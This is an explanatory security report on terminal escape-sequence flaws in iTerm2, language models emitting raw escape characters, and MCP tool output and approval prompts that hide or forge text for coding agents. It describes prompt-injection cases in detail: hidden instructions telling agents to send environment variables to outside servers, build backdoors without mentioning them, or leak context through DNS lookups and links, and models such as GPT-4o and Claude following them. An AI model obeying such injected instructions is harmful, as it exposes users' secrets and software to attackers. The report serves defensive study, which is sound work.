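The iTerm2 flaw was part of a Calif series that ran through April 2026. An earlier instalment covered flaws that AI had found in the text editors Vim and Emacs, and also examined whether a seemingly harmless action could run code. Terminal flaws seem well suited to this kind of AI search. The flaw Nguyen described didn't depend on corrupted memory or lucky timing. Finding it required reading how two parts of a program exchange messages and noticing that one of them never checks who sent them. A commenter on Hacker News said that many of these flaws are logic errors, so rewriting the emulator in a safer programming language wouldn't remove them.

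Human researchers had been finding similar flaws in iTerm2 for years, so this one was not necessarily beyond them. Stefan Grönke and Fabian Freyer of Radically Open Security found CVE-2019-9535 during an audit that Mozilla supported, and CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published it in October 2019. It was in iTerm2's integration with tmux, a program that keeps several terminal sessions running at once, and users couldn't switch the integration off. The same SSH integration had also caused a different kind of problem, a leak that involved no hostile escape sequence. Openwall's *iTerm2 < 3.5.11 logs input/output to /tmp/framer.txt on remote host* (2025) relays a notice from the vendor that some versions could leave a log of the user's session on the remote machine, where other users might be able to read it.

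### The failed image request, November 2026

Seven months after the conductor flaw, a researcher published another way to run commands from a displayed file that needed no second file. It involved the Kitty image protocol, which shows pictures in a terminal. The protocol began with the kitty emulator, and iTerm2 also supports it. Programs send the image requests as APC strings, which xterm ignores.

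According to ii4gsp (2026), in *iTerm2 Arbitrary Command Execution via Kitty Image Protocol APC Response Injection*, three faults combined:

- iTerm2 has a trust check in its handling of OSC strings, but the code for APC strings lacked it, so iTerm2 acted on an image request wherever it came from.
- When a request failed, the error reply repeated some of the attacker's text and kept the newlines in it.
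- iTerm2 wrote that reply to the shell's input without any further condition.

The shell ran the attacker's text immediately because of the newlines. This echoback was much more capable than the one in April, where everything had to pass through base64. It worked with iTerm2's default settings and in bash, zsh and fish. The sequence did not appear in the displayed text, because the emulator consumes an APC string without drawing it.

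The researcher gives the affected versions as 3.6.1 to 3.7.8 and the fixed version as 3.7.9. That range includes 3.6.10, the release that fixed the conductor flaw, so people who updated promptly in April were still vulnerable to this flaw. The April fix hardened one feature's messages but didn't cover the image code, which was a separate path to the same shell.

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a CVE number or a vendor notice, so ii4gsp's account is the only source for the version numbers. The lack of a CVE number is little indication of how serious the flaw is, since the kubectl flaw went six months without one. But an organisation that finds vulnerable software by checking its computers against CVE records could miss this flaw.

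The second fault also caused Szabo's xterm flaw of 2008 and one of kitty's flaws in 2026. In both, the emulator's reply repeated a bad request, including its newlines. Error replies may be easy to overlook because developers test a feature mostly by using it correctly. A similar check to the one missing in iTerm2 was also missing in CVE-2026-72913, the kitty flaw fixed in August. According to Red Hat, the emulator wrote data to the shell's input without authenticating it.

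### The window title returns, 2024

The 2024 flaw was much closer to Moore's original. iTerm2 had title reporting switched off until version 3.5.0, released on May 20, 2024. From then on, it ignored the user's preference and always reported the title. Leadbeater (2024) announced the problem on June 15 in *iTerm2 3.5.x title reporting bug* and called it another variant of the 2003 flaw.

He didn't think the flaw was easy to exploit, since the title couldn't contain a newline or other control characters. But Zsh is the default shell on macOS, and his attack on xterm's font query had shown that Zsh could run a command without a newline. He advised people to assume the flaw might allow code execution.

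Two days later, Leadbeater wrote that he had spoken too soon. Another researcher had independently found the same flaw, along with a way to send the missing Enter. *Abusing title reporting and tmux integration in iTerm2 for code execution* (vin01, 2024) explains that a weakness in the tmux integration, which was on by default, let an attacker send a newline after the title. With both weaknesses, displaying a file was enough to run a command without the user pressing a key.

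The title flaw is CVE-2024-38395, and the version that uses tmux is CVE-2024-38396. iTerm2 fixed title reporting in version 3.5.2, within two days of vin01's report. The additional patch for tmux was public by June 17 but not yet in a release. Calif would exploit the same kind of gap between patch and release two years later, but this one mattered less because the title fix had already made the attack harder.

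| | Title reporting, 2024 | SSH integration, April 2026 | Kitty images, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | 3.5.0 and 3.5.1 | Up to 3.6.9 | 3.6.1 to 3.7.8 |
| What reached the shell | The window title | iTerm2's encoded requests | An error reply |
| What went wrong | iTerm2 ignored a safety setting, and tmux integration let a newline in | No check that the conductor was real | No trust check, and newlines in the reply |
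| Other condition | None | A prepared program in the working directory | None reported |
| Severity | 9.8, critical | 6.9, medium | No score found |

INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38396* lists a score of 9.8 for the attack that included tmux. The difference from 6.9 is reasonable because the 2024 attack worked on anyone who displayed the text in a vulnerable version. The November flaw is similar in this respect, so it shouldn't be treated as low priority just because it has no score.

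All three flaws depended on a convenience feature that xterm's ancestors didn't have or that iTerm2 had once disabled. Nachman could turn title reporting off again with little loss. Image support and SSH integration are harder to remove because people use them, and both need the emulator to send something back. iTerm2 has an advanced setting that disables potentially insecure escape sequences. Leadbeater noted in 2024 that it worked against the title flaw but also disabled shell integration and some other features.

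### When an agent displays the file

In the published demonstrations of these flaws, a person typed `cat` or started a prepared container in a vulnerable version of iTerm2. Agents came up in the Hacker News discussion only as speculation. One commenter wondered whether Claude Code, Anthropic's shell-operating agent, might have similar flaws because its terminal interface is also elaborate. Another thought people had overlooked a simpler danger, that a readme could contain a prompt injection for any agent that reads it.

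When an agent opens a hostile file, the user's exposure to an iTerm2 flaw depends first on where the harness sends the contents. If they go only to the model, iTerm2 never receives the escape sequences and can't act on them. The model receives them as characters in a longer text and may be better able than a person to detect them, because iTerm2 hides an image request from the user, while a raw copy of the file still includes it.

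If the harness runs inside iTerm2 and prints the file's contents unchanged, the emulator receives the same bytes that `cat` would send. A harness that sanitizes the output first, or draws only a few lines of it, may pass on nothing dangerous. Gemini CLI uses a hidden screen, so a message meant for iTerm2 would reach it only by reappearing in the snapshot. Roo Code's live terminal belongs to the editor VS Code, so a flaw in iTerm2 would not affect it, although the editor's terminal could have its own flaws.

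Even a harness that prints everything raw would not reproduce the published attacks exactly. In those attacks, `cat` had finished and the shell was waiting for input when the terminal's reply arrived. An interactive agent is usually still running when it shows a command's output, so the harness would receive the reply instead of the shell. The effect would depend on how the harness treats unexpected input. Neither Nguyen nor vin01 tested this, so their demonstrations don't show whether a given agent is vulnerable.

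The April flaw required displaying a stranger's text file from inside a folder of the stranger's programs. A person may seldom do this, but coding agents do it routinely, since developers start them inside downloaded projects and they read whatever seems relevant. Attackers can also exploit such folders without a terminal emulator. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), from a news site unconnected with the forum, reports eight flaws through which a received project's Git settings could run commands by way of seven coding agents. Four were still unpatched when the article appeared in September.

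## Language models that print escape sequences

In the iTerm2 attacks, the hostile escape sequence arrived in a file or server message. A language model can also produce one. In late 2024 Leon Derczynski, a researcher at NVIDIA and the IT University of Copenhagen, reported that language models can output the escape character. If a program prints a model's answers to a terminal unchanged, anyone who can influence those answers may be able to send instructions to the terminal.

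The open-source scanner garak, which tests language models for security weaknesses, now includes tests for escape sequences. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues introduced it in *garak* (June 2024). They called language-model security a moving target because models change constantly and anyone with internet access and a decent command of language could attack one.

A week after Derczynski's account, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a follow-up, *Terminal DiLLMa*, on his blog, Embrace The Red. It describes how he turned known terminal tricks, mostly from talks by Leadbeater and another researcher, STÖK, into prompt injections. At first he didn't know whether a model would print control characters because a document told it to, but after a few tries, one did.

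Both findings are two years old and concern models that their makers have since replaced. But the mechanism has not changed, and tests from 2026 show that some newer models still print escape sequences.

### Raw and written-out escape characters

The raw escape character is a single character, code 27. Programmers usually write it out in printable characters, as a backslash followed by its code. A terminal that receives the raw character starts reading an instruction, but it displays the written-out form as ordinary text.

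The AI security company Mindgard has separate tests for written-out and raw escape sequences. In its example of the written-out form, the model repeats a string in which codes surround the words "Blinking Text". Mindgard's page on the raw form gives the same example, but only the words are visible. Someone who checks a model's answer in a web browser could therefore miss a raw sequence.

The written-out form becomes dangerous when software decodes it. Astral's *invalid-character-esc (PLE2513)*, a rule for checking Python code, recommends replacing any raw escape character in the source with the written-out form. This helps people who read the code, because the written-out form is visible in every editor, but it doesn't change the string's value. When Python runs the line, the string still contains a real escape character, and printing it sends that character to the terminal. Programs that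 read JSON decode a similar notation, and so do some shell commands.

An escape sequence written out as text is harmless in a chat window, and it is harmless in a log until a program decodes the log and prints the result to a terminal. Agents that use a shell routinely decode such text because they write code and run it.

### Three routes to raw output

A language model produces text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Most tokens are words or parts of words, but many vocabularies also include all 256 possible values of a byte so that the model can represent any text. One of those values is the escape character, so a model with such a vocabulary can output it just as it outputs a letter, although it is rarely needed.

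Rehberger's first method was to prompt the model for the character directly. He wrote that this worked well but sometimes took a couple of attempts during demonstrations. He expected better prompts and models to make it more reliable.

Late in his testing, Rehberger noticed that models can also read control characters. An attacker can therefore put the raw characters in a document and ask the model to repeat them. Rehberger found this much more reliable than asking the model to generate the characters itself.

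The third route is code execution. Many AI systems can write a short program, run it and include the output in an answer. The program can create any character, even one the model would not produce unaided. Rehberger had first noticed this with Google's Gemini, which did not reliably print certain obscure Unicode characters until he had it use its code tool.

Each route needs a different defence, unless a check is applied to the final output, which covers all three. If a harness removes control characters from everything the model reads, it blocks reflection, but the model can still generate the escape character or run code that prints it. Preprocessing the input text, the first remedy on Mindgard's list, has this limitation. Training a model never to choose the escape character would leave code execution open, and that route is always available to an agent whose purpose is to run shell commands.

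### A summary that took over the screen

To see the effects, Rehberger wrote a small Python program and then extended it into dillma.py, a tool for testing attacks and defences. The user runs it from the command line with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a file to analyse. The program sends both to the model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o in the first demonstration, and prints the answer to the terminal without checking it.

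In that first demonstration, the user asked the model to summarize a file from an attacker. The model followed instructions in the file and put escape sequences in its answer, which made the terminal beep and display coloured, flashing text. In a second demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the answer changed the colour, moved the cursor, cleared the screen and made the terminal beep.

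Neither demonstration did lasting harm, but clearing the screen and moving the cursor let an attacker control what the user sees, including what appears to be the model's answer. Rehberger's list of tests also included renaming the window, hiding text, deleting text with backspaces, and freezing the program by having the model repeat one character many times.

The user in these demonstrations was not careless by ordinary standards. Many people know not to run a stranger's program, and some know not to display a stranger's file with `cat`. Once a model has read such a file, its answer is as untrustworthy as the file, though asking for a summary seems safer than doing either because the user never opens the file.

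Rehberger also noticed that the preview version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest, followed very simple injections more readily than the regular version did. He gave no counts, so this is only an impression, but it suggests that a routine model update can change how vulnerable a program is even if the program's code stays the same.

Rehberger wrote dillma.py for these tests. The attack's success shows that a program built this way is vulnerable, but not that any particular commercial agent was.

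### Leaking data through links and name lookups

Screen effects send the attacker's instructions to the user's machine. Rehberger also showed two ways to send data from the user's machine to the attacker. The data came from the model's context, which is all the input the model has when it answers, including the system prompt, the user's request and any attached files.

Some terminals support an OSC sequence that turns text into a clickable link. An attacker can inject an instruction for the model to print a link to the attacker's server, with data from the context in the address. If the user opens the link, the server receives that data. The visible text need not show where the link goes. Researchers had already found this kind of leak in web-based chatbots, where the link is written in markdown, a simple formatting language. Rehberger had not expected it to work in terminals too.

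The attack failed in Apple's Terminal, which doesn't support clickable links of this kind. VS Code's built-in terminal does support them, but when the user clicks one, it asks for confirmation before opening the address. The confirmation helps only if the user reads the address and notices that part of it doesn't belong.

The other leak required no click and used the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. A request to look up a name normally reaches a server run by the domain's owner. If an attacker owns the domain and the first part of the name contains someone's data, the lookup sends that data to the attacker even if no page loads.

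Leadbeater showed in his 2023 DEF CON talk that an escape sequence can make Apple's Terminal look up a name in DNS. Rehberger found that this still worked more than a year later. He used Gemini's code tool to produce the sequence more reliably, and demonstrated a leak that began when the terminal displayed the model's answer. According to Embrace The Red, anything in the model's context could leak this way. A DNS name can hold only about 250 characters, so a single lookup could carry a password or an access key but not a long document.

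| Effect | Where Rehberger showed it | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, flashing text, cursor movement, clearing the screen | His own program in a terminal | Support varies between emulators |
| Link containing data from the context | VS Code's terminal | The user must click and then confirm; Apple's Terminal has no such links |
| DNS lookup containing data from the context | Apple's Terminal | Specific to that emulator; no action by the user needed |

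Of the two leaks, the link did not affect users of Apple's Terminal but the lookup did, so choosing an emulator with fewer features did not guarantee safety. Rehberger also had a model write to the clipboard, which in certain terminals could lead to code execution.

Users of dillma.py could protect themselves with an option that prints control characters as visible symbols, but it was off by default. Rehberger recommended that real applications encode control characters by default, with an option to turn encoding off where a program needs the sequences. He also suggested allowing only characters on an approved list and testing each application end to end.

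### How garak tests for the weakness

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, explain that garak has two main kinds of component. A probe sends prompts meant to provoke a particular kind of bad output, and a detector examines the response for it. The documentation for garak lists three probes for escape sequences:

| Probe | What it does | On by default |
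|---|---|---|
| AnsiEscaped | Tries to make the model print sequences in written-out form | Yes |
| AnsiRaw | Tries to make the model print sequences with raw control characters | Yes |
| AnsiRawTokenizerHF | Searches the model's vocabulary for tokens that contain raw sequences | No |

The first two probes send prompts to the model and count the responses where the detector finds an escape sequence. The scanner puts the raw probe in tier 1, its most serious group, and the written-out probe in tier 3. This ranking makes sense because a raw sequence needs only a terminal to take effect, while a written-out one also needs a program to decode it.

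The tokenizer check works differently because it doesn't ask the model to write anything. It goes through the vocabulary and makes one test case for each risky token, plus one for a harmless token. The detector fails every risky token and passes the harmless one. The score is the share that passes:

score = 1 / (number of risky tokens + 1)

If a vocabulary has no risky tokens, the only test case is the harmless one, and the score is 100%. With four risky tokens, one of five test cases passes, so the score is 20%. A single risky token halves the score, however many harmless tokens the vocabulary contains. Going from nine risky tokens to ten lowers it only from 10% to about 9%. The developers wanted a big alert if the vocabulary contains anything bad and a perfect score if it doesn't.

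The formula is useful as a warning but measures danger poorly, because a risky token may be one the model almost never chooses. A model may also be able to assemble a sequence from smaller pieces, such as the escape character followed by ordinary punctuation and digits, even if no single token contains the whole sequence. The check runs only on models that garak loads through Hugging Face's software, so it can't inspect a commercial model whose vocabulary is private.

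### Measurements from 2026

AVID, a public database of failures in AI systems, published results from these probes in February and March 2026. AVID (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 passed 52 of 58 attempts on the raw probe, which means that the detector found a raw sequence in the other six. Two smaller models did worse:

| Model | Developer | Form tested | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
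|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | Moonshot AI | Raw | 58 | 6 | 10% |
| rnj-1-instruct | Essential AI | Raw | 58 | 12 | 21% |
| gemma-3n-E4B-it | Google | Raw | 58 | 19 | 33% |
| rnj-1-instruct | Essential AI | Written-out | 51 | 36 | 71% |

All three models printed raw sequences more than a year after Derczynski's finding. AVID recorded rates from a tenth of attempts for Kimi K2 to a third for Google's model. In AVID's test, Essential AI's model failed the raw probe far less often than the written-out one, which it failed in 36 of 51 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two probes use different numbers of attempts, but a gap in this direction is to be expected. Source code and manuals contain many written-out sequences, and printing them is often useful when a model helps programmers.

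These rates don't measure how often an attack would succeed. The probes prompted the model directly, whereas in Rehberger's demonstrations the instruction was inside a document that the user had asked the model to summarize. A model might comply with a direct prompt but ignore an instruction in a document. However, AVID marks Kimi K2's result green, which seems generous for a security test, because an attacker needs only one wording that works and can reuse it.

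Padmakumar and colleagues note that garak's detectors rely on fixed patterns and similar rules, so they find what their developers anticipated. A detector can miscount because it may miss bad output in a form it doesn't recognize or mistake a refusal for compliance. The researchers also warn that developers may tune their models to a fixed set of tests, which can create a false sense of security. They still list non-printable escape codes among the weaknesses of models that write code.

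AVID's *Database* classes these results as measurements. It reserves the next category up, "detection", for measurements that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical. By March 2026 it listed escape-sequence tests for five publicly downloadable models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a small Mistral model. It listed none for the closed models behind most commercial agents, so the figures don't establish how readily those models print raw sequences.

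### From a model's ability to a vulnerable application

A model is not defective just because it can print the escape character. A programmer who wants help with a coloured menu or a progress bar needs an answer that contains escape sequences, usually written out as visible text. The same model may also serve a website, a phone app and a command-line tool. A raw escape character does nothing on the website or in the app, because neither is a terminal.

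An attack like Rehberger's requires hostile text to reach the model and the model to follow it. The harness must then pass the resulting characters to the terminal unchanged, and the emulator must support the function they call. Some effects also require the user to act, such as by accepting the confirmation in VS Code. A failure on garak's raw probe shows only that the model can supply the character. In Gemini CLI, command output passes through the hidden screen but the model's own answer does not, so a developer has to check both paths.

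A high score also doesn't show that the terminal is safe, because even a model with a perfect score on every probe could run a command whose output contains raw sequences, or open a file that has them. A harness that encodes control characters just before printing them protects the terminal whichever model it uses.

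## Tool output hidden from the user but read by the model

A harness also prints text from MCP servers, which supply an agent's outside tools. In April 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits published Keith Hoodlet's *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, which reports tests in which version 0.2.76 of Anthropic's Claude Code did not filter escape sequences in tool descriptions or tool output.

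This attack targets the model, which follows an ordinary prompt injection in plain English. The escape sequence only hides the injection from the user, whereas the attacks on iTerm2 and other emulators used escape sequences to reach the shell.

### How MCP text reaches the user and the model

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) explains that the harness typically shows the user some version of each tool's description once, in an approval dialog, and gives the model the full text on every later turn. MCP does not require the two versions to match.

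Trail of Bits calls an injection in a tool description "line jumping", because the description reaches the model before anyone has used the tool. A server's author can therefore send text to the model even if the user connects the server and never calls its tools.

### The hidden package server

The post's example is a server with one tool, which supposedly provides information about the user's local network. The tool's description told the model to call it before answering any question about programming, security or IT, and claimed that audits and European privacy law required this.

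The tool returned a few sentences about the user's Linux, Windows and Mac computers. The sentence about Windows said that Python downloads had to come from a particular server. An escape sequence before that sentence turned the text white, and another after it restored the normal colour. On a white background, the user saw only the harmless sentences with a gap between them, while the model received the full text. When the user asked for help, Claude recommended the server.

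An attacker who controls a package server can supply altered software to anyone who follows such advice, and developers often pass on to their own users what they install. Trail of Bits demonstrated the recommendation but didn't report that anyone installed a package from the server.

The post describes a single example, gives no success rate, and doesn't compare it with the same sentence in a visible colour. The tool's description contained no escape sequences, so anyone who read it would have seen an instruction, partly in capital letters, for the model to consult the tool before doing anything else. Trail of Bits found that Claude Code didn't filter descriptions either, so an attacker could have tried to hide that instruction too, but this example relied on the user not reading it or not objecting.

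### Four ways to mislead the user

Trail of Bits demonstrated only the colour change. For three other effects, it published sample text and explained what a terminal would do with it. All four work only if the harness passes the sequences to the terminal unchanged.

| Effect | What the user sees | What the model receives | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the colour of its background | A blank space | The full text, with colour codes around it | A match with the user's background |
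| Text overwritten after a cursor movement | The harmless text that came later | Both texts | The width of the window and the length of both texts |
| A cleared screen | Only what came after the clearing | Everything | The user not noticing the jump or finding the text by scrolling back |
| A link with a false label | An address the user trusts | Both addresses | An emulator that supports links, and a click |

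The colour trick works only if the text matches the background. The published sequence made the text white and left the background at the terminal's default. According to the post, that default is white in most terminals, but many developers use a dark background, where bright white text would probably attract attention. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a theme, added in version 2.1.111 on April 16, that follows the terminal's light or dark mode, so the company evidently expects both. Even when the colours match, selecting the text with the mouse will usually reveal it.

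Overwriting works on any background. In the sample text, an instruction tells the model to send the user's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server. The terminal then moves the cursor back up and overwrites the instruction with a report that a code scan found no vulnerabilities. The attacker has to decide in advance how many lines to move up, but the number the instruction fills depends on the width of the user's window, so a wrong guess leaves part of it showing. The report must also be long enough to cover the whole instruction, unlike "ok" in the earlier example, which was too short to cover "draft".

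Clearing the screen can hide much more text. The sample output contains a paragraph telling the model to build a backdoor into the user's software and not to mention it. An escape sequence then erases the screen, and the output continues with an ordinary list of the user's servers. Blank lines make it look as if long output had scrolled past. The sequence erases only what is on the screen, so a user who scrolls back may still find lines that had already moved off the top.

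The false link targets the user instead of the model. Its label is the address of a legitimate login page, but clicking it opens the attacker's site, which can ask for a password or try to attack the browser. Unlike Rehberger's links, it doesn't have to carry any data, but like them, it depends on which terminal emulator the user has.

If a harness draws the output on a hidden screen and gives the model only the resulting text, neither the user nor the model would see overwritten or erased instructions, so an injection that relied on them would fail. The model could still read text printed in the background's colour.

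### Claude Code since version 0.2.76

Trail of Bits quotes no reply from Anthropic. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a public reply, or of a release note announcing that Claude Code now filters all MCP output. Anthropic may have added this filtering without announcing it, since Claude Code does remove escape codes from some text. AI Tools Aggregator's *Claude Code v2.1.91 Released* (2026) lists a faster function for removing them among that version's improvements, but doesn't specify which text the function cleans.

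Other changes each deal with one kind of text. The April entries in this table come from Anthropic's changelog, and the August entry comes from *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.228*, a copy of that version's notes. Anthropic (2026) lists the October and November changes by date, and Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the December notes.

| Version or date in 2026 | Change |
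|---|---|
| 2.1.105, April 13 | Fixed garbled output when shell commands print clickable file links |
| 2.1.111, April 16 | Fixed web addresses in shell and MCP output that users couldn't click when they ran over a line |
| 2.1.228, August | Began sanitizing and labelling the descriptions of skills (instruction files for the model) synced from a user's Claude account |
| October 2 | Stopped a built-in GitHub command in cloud sessions from sending control characters in file names and error messages to the terminal |
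| October 5 | Began refusing shell commands in skills if they contain raw control characters other than tab and newline |
| November 6 | Began showing some links in the VS Code extension, such as those to Claude's sign-in pages, as plain text with the address |
| 2.1.335, early December | Removed colour codes from the project status that the model reads at the start of a conversation, which appeared with one Git setting |

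The October 2 and December fixes show that control characters were still reaching the terminal in one place and the model in another more than a year after the Trail of Bits post. The finding is firm for version 0.2.76, but none of the entries establishes whether white text from an MCP server would still be invisible to the user in a current version.

Add-ons can bring back a problem that the harness has solved. Claude HUD, an add-on that shows a status display in Claude Code, made clickable links from the current folder's name and the current Git branch's web address. Versions up to 0.0.12 didn't filter either value, according to Mondoo's *CVE 2026 47090*, so someone who controlled either one could change colours, forge a prompt or write to the clipboard. The flaw's severity is only 2.4 out of 10, and the developers have fixed it.

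### Other command-line agents

Trail of Bits tested only Claude Code but warned that other command-line agents might have the same weakness. The developers of several smaller agents have since published the code that handles such output, and they made different choices:

- Crush, an open-source agent, converts escape sequences and control characters in tool content into visible text and gives them a distinct style. Bagabas, in *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool*, gives the purpose as displaying the content correctly, without unintended formatting.
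- AtomCode removes them instead. The comments in Docs.rs' *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1* present this as a defence against output that clears the screen, moves the cursor, changes the window title or writes to the clipboard. The filter keeps tabs, newlines and carriage returns.
- The code in Docs.rs' *stynx-code-tui 3.3.2* also removes the common sequences, but its stated aim is for tool output to "render cleanly".

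With any of these, the white sentence about the package server would appear in a normal colour. Crush would also show the user the colour code itself, which would look out of place in a sentence about Windows. This is close to Trail of Bits' recommendation to replace each escape character with a placeholder. Removing the sequence leaves a cleaner screen, but the user loses the clue that somebody tried to hide something.

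Some harnesses also strip escape sequences from the model's copy of the output, because a model that reads colour codes may copy them into the files it writes. All of these filters remove the escape sequences but leave the injected words, so the model still receives the injection. If a harness filtered only the model's copy, the user would still see a gap where those words should be.

### Whether hiding the text matters

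One objection is that attackers don't need to hide instructions. If users don't read tool output, they won't notice an instruction in ordinary visible text, and a model can follow it just as well.

Claude Code's design supports the first half of that objection. *Claude Code Paste Cleaner*, a guide to tidying text copied from the program, shows that the interface folds a long result into a line such as "+47 lines" with a key to expand it. Claw Times reported that version 2.1.97, released on April 8, 2026, added a Focus view that condenses tool output to a single line. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.101, released two days later, say that Claude now writes fuller summaries in this mode because the user sees only its final message.

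Users also have fewer occasions to read what the model reads. Since September 28, 2026, new sessions in the terminal and VS Code have started in auto mode by default, where a classifier judges many of the actions that users once had to approve. On October 8, Anthropic raised the limit from 2,048 to 16,384 characters for tool descriptions that the model finds by searching, so a single description can now run to several pages. Few people would read that much before clicking "allow". Nobody seems to have measured how many users read tool output, so the size of the effect is unknown.

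Rashidi built a malicious MCP server that used eight techniques to get an attacker's text to the model. All eight delivered the text, but only one, which used invisible Unicode, hid it from a human reviewer. The experiments tested delivery, with no language model deciding whether to obey, so they show that an attacker can deliver text without hiding it but not how often a visible instruction works. Rashidi also found that MCP never requires the user to approve a tool again when its description changes. An attacker can therefore show a harmless description first and, without hiding any text, replace it with a malicious one later.

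Concealment matters most when a person is checking the tool's output. In a 2025 issue filed against GitHub's MCP server, a user argued that people who can inspect a tool's responses will at least see a visible injection attempt and can stop it. The user therefore wanted the server to filter out hidden content, such as text that matches its background. The user conceded that this doesn't help agents that run unattended or with permission checks turned off, and recommended that they treat everything from an MCP server as potentially hostile.

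In the package-server example, the user could have objected, since Claude's final answer named the server. But by then the advice came from Claude, which the user presumably trusts more than a stranger's tool. If the hidden sentence had been visible in the tool's output, a careful user could have traced the strange address to its source before acting on it.

Real attackers also hide their instructions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the website doesn't display but an agent receives. It found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that project maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run tests. One attack, from July 2026, was in a bug report on Gemini CLI's project page. A maintainer would have seen an ordinary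 complaint about a startup crash, but the project's agent would also have received a hidden comment telling it to copy an access token to a place where it could leak.

The researchers looked only for hidden text, so they couldn't measure what share of attackers use it. Hidden text isn't always hostile, since two thirds of the 2,281 examples they confirmed in issues, pull requests and comments were notes that projects had left for their own agents.

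They then replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments, which on GitHub contain the instructions themselves. A harness can't get the same benefit by removing colour codes, because a terminal escape sequence only surrounds the instruction or follows it. Removing the sequence makes the instruction visible, but the user still has to stop the attack. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes concealment like GitHub's in skill files, where someone who reviews the formatted document misses comments that the model reads.

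### What remains for an investigator

Concealment can also cause problems after the session ends. If a user discovers weeks later that a project contains a package from an unknown server, someone will have to work out where the recommendation came from. The terminal display will not show the source, but the harness may have kept the text it gave the model.

Claude Code has started to record more of what it sends to the model. On September 25, 2026, Anthropic added MCP tool output to the records that organisations can send to their monitoring systems if they turn on content logging. Since October 14, the transcripts stored on the user's computer have also included the system prompt, tools and parameters of each request to the model. The colour code changed only how the terminal displayed the sentence, so an investigator can search these records for the server's address.

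Displaying the decoded record in a terminal can hide the sentence from an investigator again, because the terminal applies the same colour code. If the record is a JSON file, a text editor shows both the sentence and the codes around it, because JSON stores the escape character in written-out form. On October 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code's JSON output to also write out C1 controls and some invisible Unicode characters, which JSON allows in raw form.

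Bright Security's *Detecting ANSI Escape Sequence Injection in MCP Servers with DAST* describes an automated scanner that follows the same principle. It inspects raw responses because displaying or cleaning them first would destroy the evidence. The scanner reports a flaw only if an escape character, a known instruction and a unique marker all appear in a single field that the model reads. Bright Security sells the scanner and gives no detection rates.

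Bright Security also warns about hidden text that an attacker saves in a shared note or database record. An agent may read it through an MCP tool much later, in another user's session. That session's log shows which tool returned the text but not who wrote it, so an investigator also needs the history of the note or record to find the author.

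## Forged text in approval prompts and logs

Escape sequences can also change what a user sees when approving an agent's action. Before the agent runs a command or calls a tool, its harness often prints an approval prompt that describes the action and waits for an answer. If the user agrees, the harness carries out the action it has stored, regardless of what the screen showed. When part of the prompt comes from an untrusted source and can contain escape sequences, the user may approve a different action from the one displayed.

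### What a prompt tells the user

An agent that uses the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) describes each tool call to the editor with a title and a kind. The title is a phrase for the user, such as "Reading configuration file". The kind is a broad category that helps the editor choose an icon. In *tool call name* (July 2026), protocol contributor benbrandt pointed out that neither identifies the tool, because many tools share a kind and an agent may translate a title or generate it from the tool's input. An editor therefore couldn't reliably show whether the agent was about to use its file reader or its shell tool.

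The protocol gained an optional field for the tool's name, and the field became stable on September 17, 2026. An editor may show the name as a secondary label or not at all. The agent supplies the name, and the protocol sets no rules for its format, so a program that prints it in a terminal has to sanitize it like the title.

Titles can mislead even without an attack. In March 2026 a user reported in Gemini CLI's *ACP* (2026) that the agent was putting conversational text into the title along with the command. The JetBrains editor tried to colour the whole title as a command, which made it jumbled and hard to review. Another title in the report was a block of raw data with the command somewhere inside it.

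That second prompt let the user allow the call once, reject it, always allow that tool, or always allow everything from the same server. A user who misread the prompt and chose one of the "always" answers would also have approved later calls without seeing another prompt.

### Tool titles in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can use from a command line or through chat services. A flaw in it, CVE-2026-35651, let tool titles carry escape sequences into approval prompts and permission logs, according to OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. Anyone who controlled a tool's title could alter what the terminal displayed when OpenClaw asked for approval. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE number, credits the discovery to Nathan (@nexrin) and KeenSecurityLab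 in *OpenClaw 2026.2.13 < 2026.3.25*.

OpenClaw already had a function for removing escape sequences, but the code in Koc (2026), a set of patches from March 10 and 11, shows that it recognized only colour codes and clickable links. It would have let through sequences that move the cursor or erase text, which can hide one piece of text behind another. OpenClaw also used the function to measure how much space text would take up in a table, which only required recognizing the sequences that OpenClaw itself prints. This may explain why the function recognized so few.

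The fix makes OpenClaw sanitize a tool's title at the source, before the prompt or the log uses it, and extends the filter to remove all CSI sequences. Both changes were needed because the filter had no effect on titles that bypassed it, and the old version didn't remove cursor movements.

Earlier in March, Bill's *fix(config): sanitize validation log output to prevent control character injection* had already changed how OpenClaw logs errors in its configuration file, because a crafted file could put misleading text on the terminal. The change did not cover tool titles.

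The flaw scores 4.3 out of 10 under the older version of the standard severity scoring system and 5.3 under the newer one, both medium severity. Under either version, an attacker needs no account on the victim's system but does need the victim to take part, if only by looking at the prompt. The only harm included in either score is a limited loss of integrity, meaning that some of the displayed information may be false. NVD's *CVE-2026-35651 Detail* (2026) repeats the 5.3 score, but NVD had not assigned its own when the record appeared on April 10.

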